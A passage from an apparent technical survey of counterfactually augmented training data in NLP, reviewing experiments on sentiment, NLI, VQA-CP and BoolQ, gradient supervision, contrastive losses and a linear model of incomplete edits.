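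In the last row, the Bi-LSTM trained on 19,000 originals and 1,700 edits scored 79.5% on edited reviews, well below the 92.0% it reached with far fewer originals. More than 17,000 of the originals had no edited partner, so most of the correlations between words like "horror" and the label remained in the data.

Kaushik and colleagues also tested the classifiers on unedited Twitter posts, Yelp reviews, and Amazon reviews of items such as software and beauty products. Each entry below gives the accuracy after training on 3,400 originals, then after training on the mixture of the same size. ELMo is an earlier method for pretraining word representations, which the researchers combined with an LSTM.

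| Test data | BERT | Bi-LSTM | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80.0% → 85.1% | 65.9% → 82.7% | 79.1% → 78.4% |
| Twitter | 79.3% → 82.9% | 55.3% → 68.7% | 69.5% → 70.0% |
| Yelp | 85.3% → 89.4% | 78.0% → 86.2% | 82.0% → 87.2% |

Across all five models and three datasets, the mixture did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. ELMo on Amazon was the exception.

### Accuracy on sentence pairs

| Training pairs (BERT) | SNLI test | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
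|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67k original | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8.3k original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8.3k, original and edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500k original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

On SNLI, the edited data helped most with edited premises. BERT did better on these premises after training on 8,300 mixed pairs than after training on 500,000 originals. It did better on edited hypotheses after training on the 500,000 originals.

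The hypothesis-only shortcut explains much of this difference. When editors change the premise, the same hypothesis appears with all three labels, so a rule based only on the hypothesis can be right for at most one of the three versions. When they change the hypothesis, they write a new sentence for each label and can repeat the habits of the original workers. "No" was among the words they most often inserted to create a contradiction.

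Kaushik and colleagues measured this with a Bi-LSTM that took only hypotheses as input. After training on all of SNLI, it scored 69.0% on the original test pairs, 53.2% on edited hypotheses and 15.4% on edited premises. The last figure is far below chance because whenever the classifier gives a hypothesis its original label, it is wrong for both edited premises. In the other 31% of cases it is right for one of the two, which gives an expected accuracy of 15.5%.

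The hypothesis-only model scored 44.0% on the original test pairs after training on the mixture of original and edited pairs, down from 69.0% after training on SNLI. Part of the drop came from having about 60 times less training data. The model scored 60.2% when trained on 8,300 original pairs, so the edits account for about 16 of the 25 points.

### Edited examples as a test

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used the same kind of edit only for testing. A contrast set *C(x)* is a sample of correctly labelled inputs close to a test example *x*:

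$$C(x) \subseteq \{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \epsilon\}.$$

Here *d* measures distance, $\epsilon$ is a small number, and the label $y'$ usually differs from the label of *x*. There is no good formula for the distance between two texts, so experts, in most cases the dataset's creators, judged which changes were small. They did not look at a model's answers while editing, because that would have tailored the test to that model's weaknesses.

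A model's consistency is the percentage of sets in which it gets every example right, including the original. A shortcut that uses only features the edit leaves unchanged gives the same answer to both versions of a review, so its consistency is zero, even though its accuracy over both versions is 50%.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and accuracy fell on all ten. The table shows results for four of them. The DROP scores are F1, which allows partial credit.

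| Task | Original test | Contrast set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of IMDb reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Whether a sentence is true of two photographs (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Numerical questions about a text (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| What a prepositional phrase attaches to (English parsing) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

In the parsing task, a program must recognise that "with forks" belongs to the verb in "We ate spaghetti with forks", while "with meatballs" belongs to the noun. A consistency of 17.3% means the parser rarely changed its answer when the phrase changed.

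Harder examples explain only part of the drop. People scored 94.3% on original IMDb reviews and 93.9% on edited ones. On Quoref, a reading test about who or what a pronoun refers to, people lost 6.8 points, while the model lost 15.1.

For IMDb, Gardner and colleagues edited the same reviews as Kaushik and colleagues and used the same BERT set-up, so the two sets of edits are comparable. One edit changed "felt quite sick by the end" to "felt quite happy" but kept the statement that the film "got a bad review in the paper". A classifier's accuracy on edited text depends on who edited it. BERT scored 84.2% on the edits by Gardner's experts, about four points below the 88.3% it scored on the edits by Kaushik's crowd workers after training on 19,000 original reviews.

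A model that scores poorly on a contrast set has the wrong rule near some examples, but a high score cannot confirm that its rule is right, because no set contains every possible edit. Gardner and colleagues kept contrast sets out of the training data because a model could learn new shortcuts from the edits. In the CAD experiments, the same pool of workers followed the same instructions for both the training and the test edits, so for a classifier trained on the mixture, the edited test is closer to an i.i.d. test than to an OOD test.

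The edited reviews seem to have had a recognisable style, since BERT could tell them from originals with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier could in principle use that style to treat "horror" as negative in original reviews and positive in edited ones. The risk seems smaller on SNLI, where BERT stayed within about three points of the 66.7% it would get by always choosing the larger class. Edited reviews were also easier to learn. A linear classifier trained and tested on them scored 91.2%, compared with 80.0% for one trained and tested on originals.

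In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), Howard, Singer and colleagues later reported a similar pattern. Training on the crowd workers' edits gave the best accuracy on human-edited tests, but training on text from the NeuroCounterfactuals generator did better on most out-of-distribution tests. They suggest that the crowd workers' edits may have done best on human-edited tests simply because the training and test edits were similar.

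The Amazon, Twitter and Yelp results are better evidence, because those texts contain no edits that a classifier could recognise. Training on the mixture instead of 3,400 original reviews raised BERT's accuracy by 9.0 points on edited reviews, but by only 3.6 to 5.1 points on these three independent datasets. The Bi-LSTM gained 32.4 points on edited reviews and 8.2 to 16.8 on the independent datasets. Kaushik and colleagues reported no such independent test for NLI. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found no advantage there over a similar amount of unedited data.

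## Training on the relation between paired examples, 2020 to 2024

Kaushik and colleagues mixed edited reviews with the originals without using the record of which edit belonged to which original. Teney and colleagues argue that this discards useful information, because the pairing shows which changes turned a positive review negative or a negative one positive, and the labels alone do not. Their method, gradient supervision, adds a term based on these changes to the loss.

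### Gradient supervision

Suppose that a network turns an input vector *x* into an output *f(x)* between 0 and 1. The vector is a numerical representation of an image or text, not the raw pixels or words. The gradient of the output with respect to the input,

$$g_i = \nabla_x f(x_i),$$

points in the direction in which a small change to $x_i$ raises the output fastest. If $x_i$ has the label 0 and its counterfactual $x_j$ has the label 1, the vector from one to the other is the target for this gradient:

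$$\hat g_i = x_j - x_i.$$

The new loss measures the angle between the two vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GS} = 1 - \frac{g_i\cdot\hat g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert\hat g_i\rVert}.$$

It is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles, and 2 when they are opposite. The paper defines the target as the vector from any example to its counterfactual, without specifying which has the label 0. But for a single output, the target has to point from the example labelled 0 to the one labelled 1, because the gradient always points towards higher outputs.

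The justification is a first-order approximation, $f(x_j) \approx f(x_i) + g_i\cdot(x_j - x_i)$. For a gradient of a given length, the output changes most between the two examples when the gradient is parallel to the line between them. The approximation requires the examples to be close together, which minimal edits are meant to achieve.

The network trains on the total loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{main} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{GS},$$

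where $\mathcal{L}_{main}$ is the ordinary loss on labels and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. Training normally uses backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to calculate how the loss depends on each parameter. Here the loss already contains a gradient with respect to the input, so the program must differentiate that gradient again with respect to the parameters. These second-order derivatives cost two extra backpropagations through the whole model for each batch of examples.

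A two-dimensional example shows what the loss adds. Suppose $(-1, 1)$ has label 0 and $(1, 1)$ has label 1, so the target is $(2, 0)$. A simple classifier computes a score $w\cdot x + b$ and converts it into an output between 0 and 1, where a positive score means label 1. Its gradient always points in the direction of its weights *w*.

| Weights *w* | Constant *b* | Score at (−1, 1) | Score at (1, 1) | Gradient loss | Score at (−1, 3) |
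|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.29 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Both classifiers give the two training examples the same scores, so their ordinary loss is the same. Their gradient loss differs: it is $1 - 2/(\sqrt{2}\times 2) \approx 0.29$ for the weights (1, 1) and zero for (1, 0). The classifiers assign a new example at $(-1, 3)$ to different classes, and if the second coordinate is a spurious feature, the one with weights (1, 0) is correct.

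The second coordinate could also be a core feature that the editor did not change. Gradient supervision would still push that feature's weight towards zero, because the loss depends only on what changed within the pair.

### Results and the random-pair control

Teney and colleagues tested the method on images and text. The images came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. An image-editing network had removed selected objects, changing their labels from present to absent. Some edited scenes were unusual, such as a surfboard with nobody on it. For text, they used the edited IMDb reviews and SNLI sentence pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had collected.

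As a control, they also applied the gradient loss to random pairs of examples. If even an arbitrary constraint on the gradient helps, random pairs should work about as well as real ones.

| Training | COCO, edited | IMDb, edited | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edited examples | 58.1 | 55.3 | 78.6 | 61.0 | 82.8 | 46.0 |
| Edited examples mixed in | 64.0 | 88.7 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 87.4 | 42.4 |
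| Also gradient supervision | 65.2 | 91.2 | 81.6 | 65.4 | 88.8 | 46.8 |
| Gradient loss on random pairs | 63.9 | 52.0 | 47.4 | 61.2 | 57.4 | 45.7 |
| Chance | 3.9 | 49.2 | 47.3 | 53.3 | 45.4 | 31.9 |

The COCO scores are mean average precision (mAP), which is high when a model ranks the images that contain an object above those that do not. The other scores are accuracies in percent. On COCO, adding edited images raised the score by 5.9 points, and gradient supervision added another 1.2. The gradient loss on random pairs gave almost the same score as plain mixing, which supports the claim that the pairing itself helped. On the 614 edited images whose combinations of objects never appeared in training, gradient supervision raised the score from 56.0 to 57.7, while random pairs gave 56.1.

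On sentiment, the new loss added 2.5 points on edited reviews and between 0.8 and 2.3 points on the three datasets from other sources. Training on random pairs reduced accuracy to near chance on most of the tests. However, the gradient loss had a weight of 20 in this experiment, so meaningless targets could easily overwhelm the labels. The drop therefore shows mainly that wrong targets lower accuracy.

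The MultiNLI result is harder to attribute to the pairing. Training on edited data alone cut accuracy from 46.0% to 42.4%, and adding gradient supervision raised it to 46.8%. But random pairs raised it to 45.7%, three quarters of that gain. Most of the benefit on this test could therefore have come from regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

The text models were also very small. The sentiment model read at most 32 tokens (words or punctuation marks) of each review, averaged their 50-dimensional vectors, and passed the average to a linear classifier. The model's gradient has the same direction for every review, as in the two-dimensional example. The NLI model also averaged word vectors, so it ignored word order. Its best accuracy on the original SNLI test was 44.4%, compared with 34.6% for chance and 73.5% for BERT after training on the same kind of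 mixture. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small and list larger ones as future work.

### VQA-CP

Their fourth task was visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers a question about an image. A model can take a shortcut by relying on the wording of the question. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) observed that models tended to answer "2" to questions beginning "how many" and "white" to those beginning "what color is", regardless of the image.

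Agrawal and colleagues therefore rearranged the standard VQA datasets into an OOD benchmark, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"). They grouped the questions by their opening words and answer, then put each group into the training set or the test set. For example, if "what color is" with the answer "white" goes into training, the same opening with the answer "black" can go into the test set. Both sets contain the same kinds of image. All the existing models they tested did much worse on the rearranged data. On the second version of the dataset, the accuracy of the 2016 VQA Challenge winner fell from 59.7% to 36.3%.

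Teney and colleagues made counterfactuals for VQA-CP by masking the parts of the image that people had looked at when answering and changing the target so that no answer was correct. They could do this for about 7% of the training examples. Gradient supervision raised the overall accuracy of a strong model trained on these edits from 46.0% to 46.8%. All of the improvement was on yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 61.3% to 64.5%. Accuracy on "other" questions, which ask for neither yes/no nor a number, went from 46.0% to 45.9%. A weaker model trained only on "other" questions scored 43.3% without edited examples, 45.0% with them, and 44.7% with both edited examples and gradient supervision.

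Yes/no accuracy is a poor measure of progress on this benchmark. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), which Teney also led, points out that the distribution of answers in the test set is roughly the inverse of that in the training set. If most training questions with a certain opening are answered "yes", most test questions with that opening are answered "no". The researchers wrote a program that picks an answer at random without using the image, favouring answers that were rare in training for the question's opening. It scored 83% on yes/no questions and 49% on number questions, better than any published method in their comparison, and almost zero on the rest.

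Teney and his co-authors found that most published methods also relied on knowing how the benchmark was built, often by inverting the distribution of training answers. Methods not designed this way could end up doing the same because of how models were chosen. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers tuned their methods on the test set, which rewards any setting that makes a model avoid common training answers. To check that a method still worked on ordinary data, they usually retrained it on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced and the problem is barely visible. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* recommends testing the same trained model on both held-out training data and the OOD test set, and focusing on the "other" questions. In their work on gradient supervision, Teney and colleagues avoided the worst of these practices by holding out 8,000 training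 questions for validation. By the recommended measure, however, only the edited examples helped, not the gradient loss.

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) examined two other methods, HINT and SCR, which train a model to base its answers on the image regions that people consider relevant. Both methods had improved VQA-CP accuracy by 8 to 10 points. The researchers repeated the training with the wrong regions.

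| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |

The model without either method scored 40.1%. The improvement therefore did not require the relevant regions. All the variants also lowered accuracy on the training set, from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods worked as regularisation, by making the model forget which answers were common. They got a similar result, 48.9%, without any regions, by adding a penalty on just 1% of the training data that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero.

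Shrestha and colleagues did not test gradient supervision. But Teney and colleagues' edited VQA examples also have a target of zero for every answer, so part of the benefit of these examples may have the same explanation. Masking random parts of the image instead of the relevant ones would test this directly.

*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that combine images and text, still describes VQA-CP as a controlled testbed for shortcut learning. VQA-CP reveals a shortcut well, because a model that relies on common answers will fail. A higher score is harder to interpret, because a model can also get one by avoiding those answers.

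### Instance bundles

Other methods compare a model's scores for related examples, which avoids second-order derivatives. Dua, Dasigi and colleagues (2021) did this in *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension*, using groups of closely related questions with different answers ("instance bundles"), such as "Which river is longer?" and "Which river is shorter?" about the same paragraph.

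Ordinary training compares possible answers to one question. The bundle loss can also compare the questions for one answer. If *s(q, a)* is the model's score for answer *a* to question *q*, one form of the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(q_i,a_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(q_j,a_i)}},$$

where the sum covers all the questions in the bundle. A model that ignores the words "longer" and "shorter" gives an answer the same score for both questions. Its loss is then $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, however confident it is in the answer, and it can reduce this only by using the words that differ. Dua and colleagues reported gains of up to 11 percentage points on two reading-comprehension datasets, HotpotQA and ROPES. Those datasets test a different skill from the sentiment and NLI experiments, so the gains are not directly comparable.

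### PairCFR and the features that editors leave alone

Later work on edited text tried to correct a side effect of training on edited pairs, in which a model learns the core features that editors changed and neglects the ones they left alone. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this myopia in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*. For instance, a classifier trained on edited reviews mislabelled a favourable sentence that began "it's predictable, but", while the classifier trained on original reviews labelled it correctly. The researchers suggest that editors mostly replace individual words, so the model learns little about sentence structure.

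Their method splits the model's representation of a text into a part that affects the predicted label and a part that does not. For each pair, a loss penalises differences between the original and the edit in the second part. They combine this with a penalty that treats originals and edits as two environments. The method raised BERT's average accuracy on sentiment data from other sources from 88.4% with plain mixing to 90.1%, and its accuracy on MultiNLI from 63.5% to 64.7%.

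Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, instead used a contrastive loss, a kind of loss also common in pretraining. They put each original in the same batch as its edits. For an example *i*, let $P_i$ be the other examples in the batch with the same label and $N_i$ those with a different label, including its own counterfactual. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = -\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p\in P_i}\log\frac{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}+\sum_{n\in N_i}e^{s_{in}/\tau}},$$

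where $s_{ip}$ is the cosine similarity between two representations and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The total is $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{CL} + (1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{CE}$, with $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ the ordinary classification loss.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5 and an example has a similarity of 0.5 to one review with the same label, 0.9 to its own counterfactual, and 0.1 to an unrelated review with the opposite label. The loss is 1.30. Lowering the similarity to the counterfactual to 0.1 would reduce it to 0.64. The counterfactual initially contributes the largest term because it shares most of its words with the original, so training strongly pushes the model to separate the two.

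Qiu and colleagues argue that the unrelated reviews counteract myopia because they differ from the example in many ways, which encourages the model to use more features. Their derivation shows that all features can influence the training update, but not that the model will rely on the right ones. If editors never change a core feature, the labels and pairs do not distinguish it from a spurious one.

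The experiments used four pretrained language models, each trained several times. The entries below are average accuracies in percent on four sentiment tests and five NLI tests, all out-of-distribution. "Fan" is the method of Fan and colleagues.

| Model and task | Plain mixing | Gradient supervision | Fan | PairCFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa, sentiment | 87.6 | 88.1 | 89.0 | 89.9 |
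| SBERT, sentiment | 85.1 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 85.9 |
| T5, sentiment | 88.1 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 89.8 |
| BERT, NLI | 52.7 | 54.2 | 54.8 | 55.6 |
| RoBERTa, NLI | 63.8 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| SBERT, NLI | 51.6 | 51.7 | 47.6 | 53.3 |
| T5, NLI | 63.7 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 65.0 |

PairCFR did better than plain mixing in all eight comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.0 points. Gradient supervision did better than plain mixing in five and worse in three, including both with T5. This is a more informative test of gradient supervision than the one from 2020 because these models learned the tasks reasonably well. It suggests that gradient supervision has a small benefit that depends on the model.

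Qiu and colleagues also tested the claim about shuffling almost directly. Using the contrastive loss throughout, they compared batches that kept each original with its edits to batches of randomly shuffled examples. Keeping the pairs together raised average OOD accuracy in all eight comparisons, by about 0.5 to 1.4 points. With only the ordinary loss, it helped in seven of the eight and hurt T5 on NLI. The pairing seems to contain a little usable information.

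Two other results reduce how much of the improvement can be credited to the pairs. A contrastive method called CouCL, trained on the same number of unedited reviews, came within 0.4 points of PairCFR on sentiment with both RoBERTa and T5. On NLI, PairCFR left neutral sentence pairs out of the contrastive loss. Including them lowered its score with BERT from 55.6% to 53.9%, which removed more than half of the gain over plain mixing.

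None of these experiments used a model from 2025 or 2026. Qiu and colleagues describe their models as relatively old and moderately sized, and leave larger ones to future work. Gains of one or two points on BERT or T5 are weak evidence that the same losses would help a current model, which has had far more pretraining and may rely on different shortcuts.

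## Size-matched tests of edited data, 2020 to 2022

Adding edited examples to a training set also makes it larger, and more data usually helps. To test the edits themselves, researchers have to compare training sets of the same size, one with edits and one without. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton did this for film reviews in 2019, and the set with edits did better on most tests. For sentence pairs, they tested only on SNLI and edited versions of it. Later size-matched tests covered more tasks, and in several, edited data did no better than ordinary data.

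### What an edit costs

Someone with a fixed budget also needs to know how many examples of each kind the money will buy. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) studied this in *More Bang for Your Buck* using BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, each with a paragraph containing the answer. Workers added or removed up to four terms in a question to flip its answer. For instance, "Will there be a season 4 of da vinci's demons?" (no) became "Was there a season 3 of da vinci's demons?" (yes). Other workers answered the new questions, and the researchers dropped any without a consistent answer. This left 17,323 questions in 4,064 clusters, each containing an original question and its edits.

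Suppose an edit costs *r* times as much as a new question. A cluster of *c* questions then costs $1+(c-1)r$, and a budget that would pay for *b* new questions buys *C* clusters, where

$$b = (1+(c-1)r)\,C.$$

Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per question for their edited dataset and guessed that writing a new question might cost $0.60, so *r* was about one third. At that ratio, the price of 1,500 new questions buys 750 clusters of four, or 3,000 questions. They estimated that training on the clusters would be about 10% more effective on questions edited by experts and 5% on MultiRC, another reading-comprehension dataset. The model was RoBERTa, a relative of BERT pretrained on more text.

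Edited questions were worth buying when each cost up to about 0.6 times as much as a new question. When the two cost the same, a fixed budget buys equally many questions either way, so the comparison is size-matched. In that comparison, larger clusters made no difference on two of the three test sets.

Khashabi and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on the full datasets. The datasets in the first two rows below are nearly the same size, at 9,427 and 9,727 questions.

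| Training questions | BoolQ | Crowd workers' edits | Experts' edits | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BoolQ | 86.1% | 68.7% | 71.1% | 70.3% |
| Clusters | 78.6% | 78.4% | 69.3% | 76.5% |
| Both | 85.5% | 81.1% | 76.4% | 78.8% |

Training on the clusters gave better results on MultiRC, slightly worse results on the experts' edits and much worse results on BoolQ itself. The MultiRC test has only 260 questions and the expert test 339, so a difference of two points means little. The clusters also had an advantage unrelated to editing. Workers had to keep changing a question until a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ assigned low confidence to the right answer, which made the new questions unusually hard for the kind of model that was later trained on them.

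Editing a sentence may cost more than assumed. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) timed professional annotators as they wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one per label. The text boxes were empty in one version of the task, and in two others they held the premise or a similar sentence for the annotators to edit. All three versions took three to four minutes per premise, so editing saved no time. The annotators spent little more than a minute per sentence, while workers in the 2019 pilot study took about four minutes to edit one. The two groups of workers are not comparable, but neither result suggests that an edit costs a third as much as a new sentence.

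### A test with 8,300 sentence pairs

Huang, Liu and Bowman ran the missing test for NLI in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained the smaller version of RoBERTa on three kinds of data:

- the 8,300 pairs from the 2019 study, about 1,700 originals and their edits;
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, sampled five times to average out luck;
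- the 1,700 originals alone.

The comparison used median accuracy on MultiNLI, whose premises come from different genres, over 20 training runs with randomly chosen settings for each training set. Models trained on the edited data were more accurate than those trained on the 1,700 original pairs, but no more accurate than those trained on 8,300 unedited pairs.

The researchers also used challenge examples that target particular weaknesses. On most of these, the two larger sets again gave similar results. The exception was a negation test, which adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. This doesn't change the right answer, but it introduces "not", one of SNLI's cues to contradiction. The model trained on edited data did worse on this test than the other two models. Since its training data included all 1,700 originals, adding about 6,700 edited pairs made it less robust.

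Huang and colleagues counted the distinct word sequences in each training set. They suggest that edits help mainly by adding variety, and that edits add less variety than new examples do.

| Length of sequence | 8.3k ordinary pairs | 8.3k with edits | 1.7k originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6.2k | 4.8k | 3.5k |
| 2 words | 30.4k | 21.6k | 13.0k |
| 3 words | 52.3k | 36.3k | 19.9k |
| 4 words | 60.2k | 42.5k | 21.5k |

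The set with edits contains about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary set, which is expected because a minimal edit repeats most of the original sentence. The counts are consistent with the explanation but do not establish it, because the sets also differ in other ways.

MultiNLI is also a weak test of whether the edits removed the shortcut, because its hypotheses contain give-away words similar to SNLI's. Bowman and colleagues trained a model on 8,500 newly written pairs without the premises, and it scored 52.2% on MultiNLI, where guessing would give about a third, which suggests that such cues carry over between datasets. A model that stops using these cues can therefore lose accuracy on MultiNLI even if it has become better at the task.

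On SNLI pairs with edited premises, where a rule that uses only the hypothesis fails, BERT had done much better after training on the 2019 data than after training on the same number of original pairs. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' result, because the edits weakened one shortcut but did not improve the model on sentence pairs from other sources.

Bowman and colleagues got similarly mixed results. When annotators edited a copy of the premise instead of writing from scratch, the accuracy of a hypothesis-only model fell from 57.9% to 40.4%. But a model trained on the full pairs did worse on an expert-written diagnostic test (a correlation of 35.5 versus 40.5) and was a less useful starting point for learning other language tasks. The annotators did not flip the labels of existing pairs, so these results are only indirect evidence about counterfactual edits.

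### Complete and incomplete edits

Joshi and He offered a more precise explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, using a linear model. The label *y* is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has core features $x_r$ and spurious features $x_s$:

$$x_r = y\mu_r + \text{noise}, \qquad x_s = y\mu_s + \text{noise}.$$

The noise is Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and the vectors $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ each have length 1. A linear classifier outputs $w\cdot x$, and its sign is the predicted label. Least-squares regression finds the weights that satisfy

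$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,x)\,w = \mathrm{Cov}(x,y).$$

In the original data, $\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)$ is the combined vector $\mu = (\mu_r, \mu_s)$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(x,x)$ is $I + \mu\mu^T$. Because the squared length of $\mu$ is 2, the solution is $w = \mu/3$. The classifier weights the spurious features as heavily as the core ones because both have the same relation to the label. A robust classifier, fitted to the core features alone, has weights $(\mu_r/2,\ 0)$.

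A complete edit adds $-2y\mu_r$ to the core features, which shifts their mean to that of the opposite class. It also flips the label and leaves $x_s$ unchanged. Every value of $x_s$ now occurs once with each label, so $x_s$ has no covariance with the label or the core features. The regression therefore separates into two independent problems, and the solutions are $\mu_r/2$ for the core features and zero for the spurious ones. These are the weights of the robust classifier, and the editor doesn't need to identify $x_s$ to obtain them.

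Now suppose that the core features have two parts, $x_{r1}$ and $x_{r2}$, and that editors change only $x_{r1}$. When the label flips, $x_{r2}$ keeps its old value, just as $x_s$ does. Its covariance with the label also falls to zero, and the regression has no way to tell it from a spurious feature. The weights become

$$w = \left(\frac{\mu_{r1}}{1+a},\ 0,\ 0\right), \qquad a = \lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2,$$

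where *a* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the core signal the edits change. The classifier has lost the shortcut, but it has lost $x_{r2}$ as well.

Joshi and He compared the classifiers on test data in which $x_s$ no longer depends on the label. Their error measure is the average squared difference between a classifier's output and that of the robust classifier. Without edits, the difference is $\tfrac16\mu_r\cdot x_r - \tfrac13\mu_s\cdot x_s$, and its average square is $\tfrac{2}{36} + \tfrac19 = \tfrac16$. With incomplete edits, the error is

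$$\frac12 + \frac{a}{1+a} - \frac{2a}{1+a} = \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}.$$

Under the same assumptions, accuracy on the test data is $\Phi(1/\sqrt2)$ for the classifier trained without edits and $\Phi(\sqrt a)$ for the one trained with incomplete edits, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution function. The weights in the table are multiples of the corresponding part of $\mu$.

| Training data | Weight of $x_{r1}$ | Weight of $x_{r2}$ | Weight of $x_s$ | Error | Accuracy |
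|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 76.0% |
| Complete edits | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 84.1% |
| Incomplete edits, *a* = 0.3 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 70.8% |
| Incomplete edits, *a* = 0.9 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 82.9% |

Incomplete edits therefore do more harm than good when *a* is below 0.5, by either measure. Joshi and He state a threshold of 0.767, but their proof mistakenly sets the covariance between $x_{r1}$ and $x_{r2}$ to zero in the test data, although both still depend on the label. Restoring that covariance gives 0.5. The corrected threshold is somewhat more favorable to edits, and the rest of the argument is unaffected.

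Real editors don't all change the same feature. If each original has one edit, and a fraction *q* of the edits change a given core feature, then the feature's covariance with the label in the combined data is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,[\,q - (1-q)\,] = q$$

times what it was in the originals. A feature that a tenth of the editors change keeps a tenth of its covariance and looks almost spurious. By this reasoning, a more varied set of edits should help even if the number of edits stays the same.

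### One kind of edit at a time

To look for this effect in real text, Joshi and He sorted the 2019 NLI edits by type. The edits replaced single words, replaced whole phrases, inserted or deleted text, or changed a quantity or a negation. For each of the three most common types, they trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and their 700 edits, and compared it with a baseline trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. Each column of the table represents a test set of originals and edits of one type, with the number of test examples in brackets.

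| Training data | Words (406) | Phrases (640) | Insertions (376) | Deletions (250) | Quantities (206) | Negation (80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 76.8% | 74.9% | 65.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Word edits | 79.7% | 71.5% | 68.6% | 61.8% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Phrase edits | 77.1% | 75.3% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 71.3% | 66.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 70.5% | 79.3% | 69.8% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

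Training on insertions gave the best accuracy on insertions but only 55.0% on negation, where training on ordinary pairs gave 69.3%. The negation test has just 80 examples, so the gap is about 11 examples. The losses on words, phrases and quantities are smaller, at six to eight points, but come from larger tests.

These numbers depend on which training examples Joshi and He happened to draw. When they repeated the experiment with five different samples, training on insertions still did worse than training on ordinary pairs on four of the six tests, with a gap of nine points on negation. But training on either word edits or phrase edits now did better than training on ordinary pairs on all six. The evidence that training on one kind of edit hurts performance on the others is therefore fairly good for insertions but weak for word and phrase edits.

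The effect also depends on the proportion of edits. In a further test with 7,000 training pairs, only 10% of them edits, models trained with insertions and models trained with ordinary pairs both scored 77.3% on negation. The linear model predicts a similar result. If edits make up a tenth of the data, a core feature that they never change keeps 0.9 − 0.1 = 80% of its covariance with the label, but so does a spurious feature. A small share of edits therefore avoids the harm but also loses most of the benefit.

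The prediction that more varied edits would help also held. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added one type of edit at a time, starting with insertions. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose as the number of types grew. With all types included, it was higher than with ordinary pairs. They suggested using language models to generate more varied edits, and later researchers pursued this idea at length.

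Collecting more edits of the same kind worked less well. On MultiNLI, training on edited data gave higher accuracy than training on ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. With more examples, accuracy levelled off for edited data but kept rising for ordinary data. Joshi and He infer that the variety of edits grows more slowly than their number. This also explains the result of Huang and colleagues, who used all 8,300 pairs.

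When the same experiment was run on BoolQ, more edited data lowered the score on MultiRC, whereas Khashabi and colleagues had found that the full edited set raised it by six points. The two teams used different measures (F1 and accuracy), which may explain part of the disagreement, but neither result seems reliable enough to settle whether edits help on this task.

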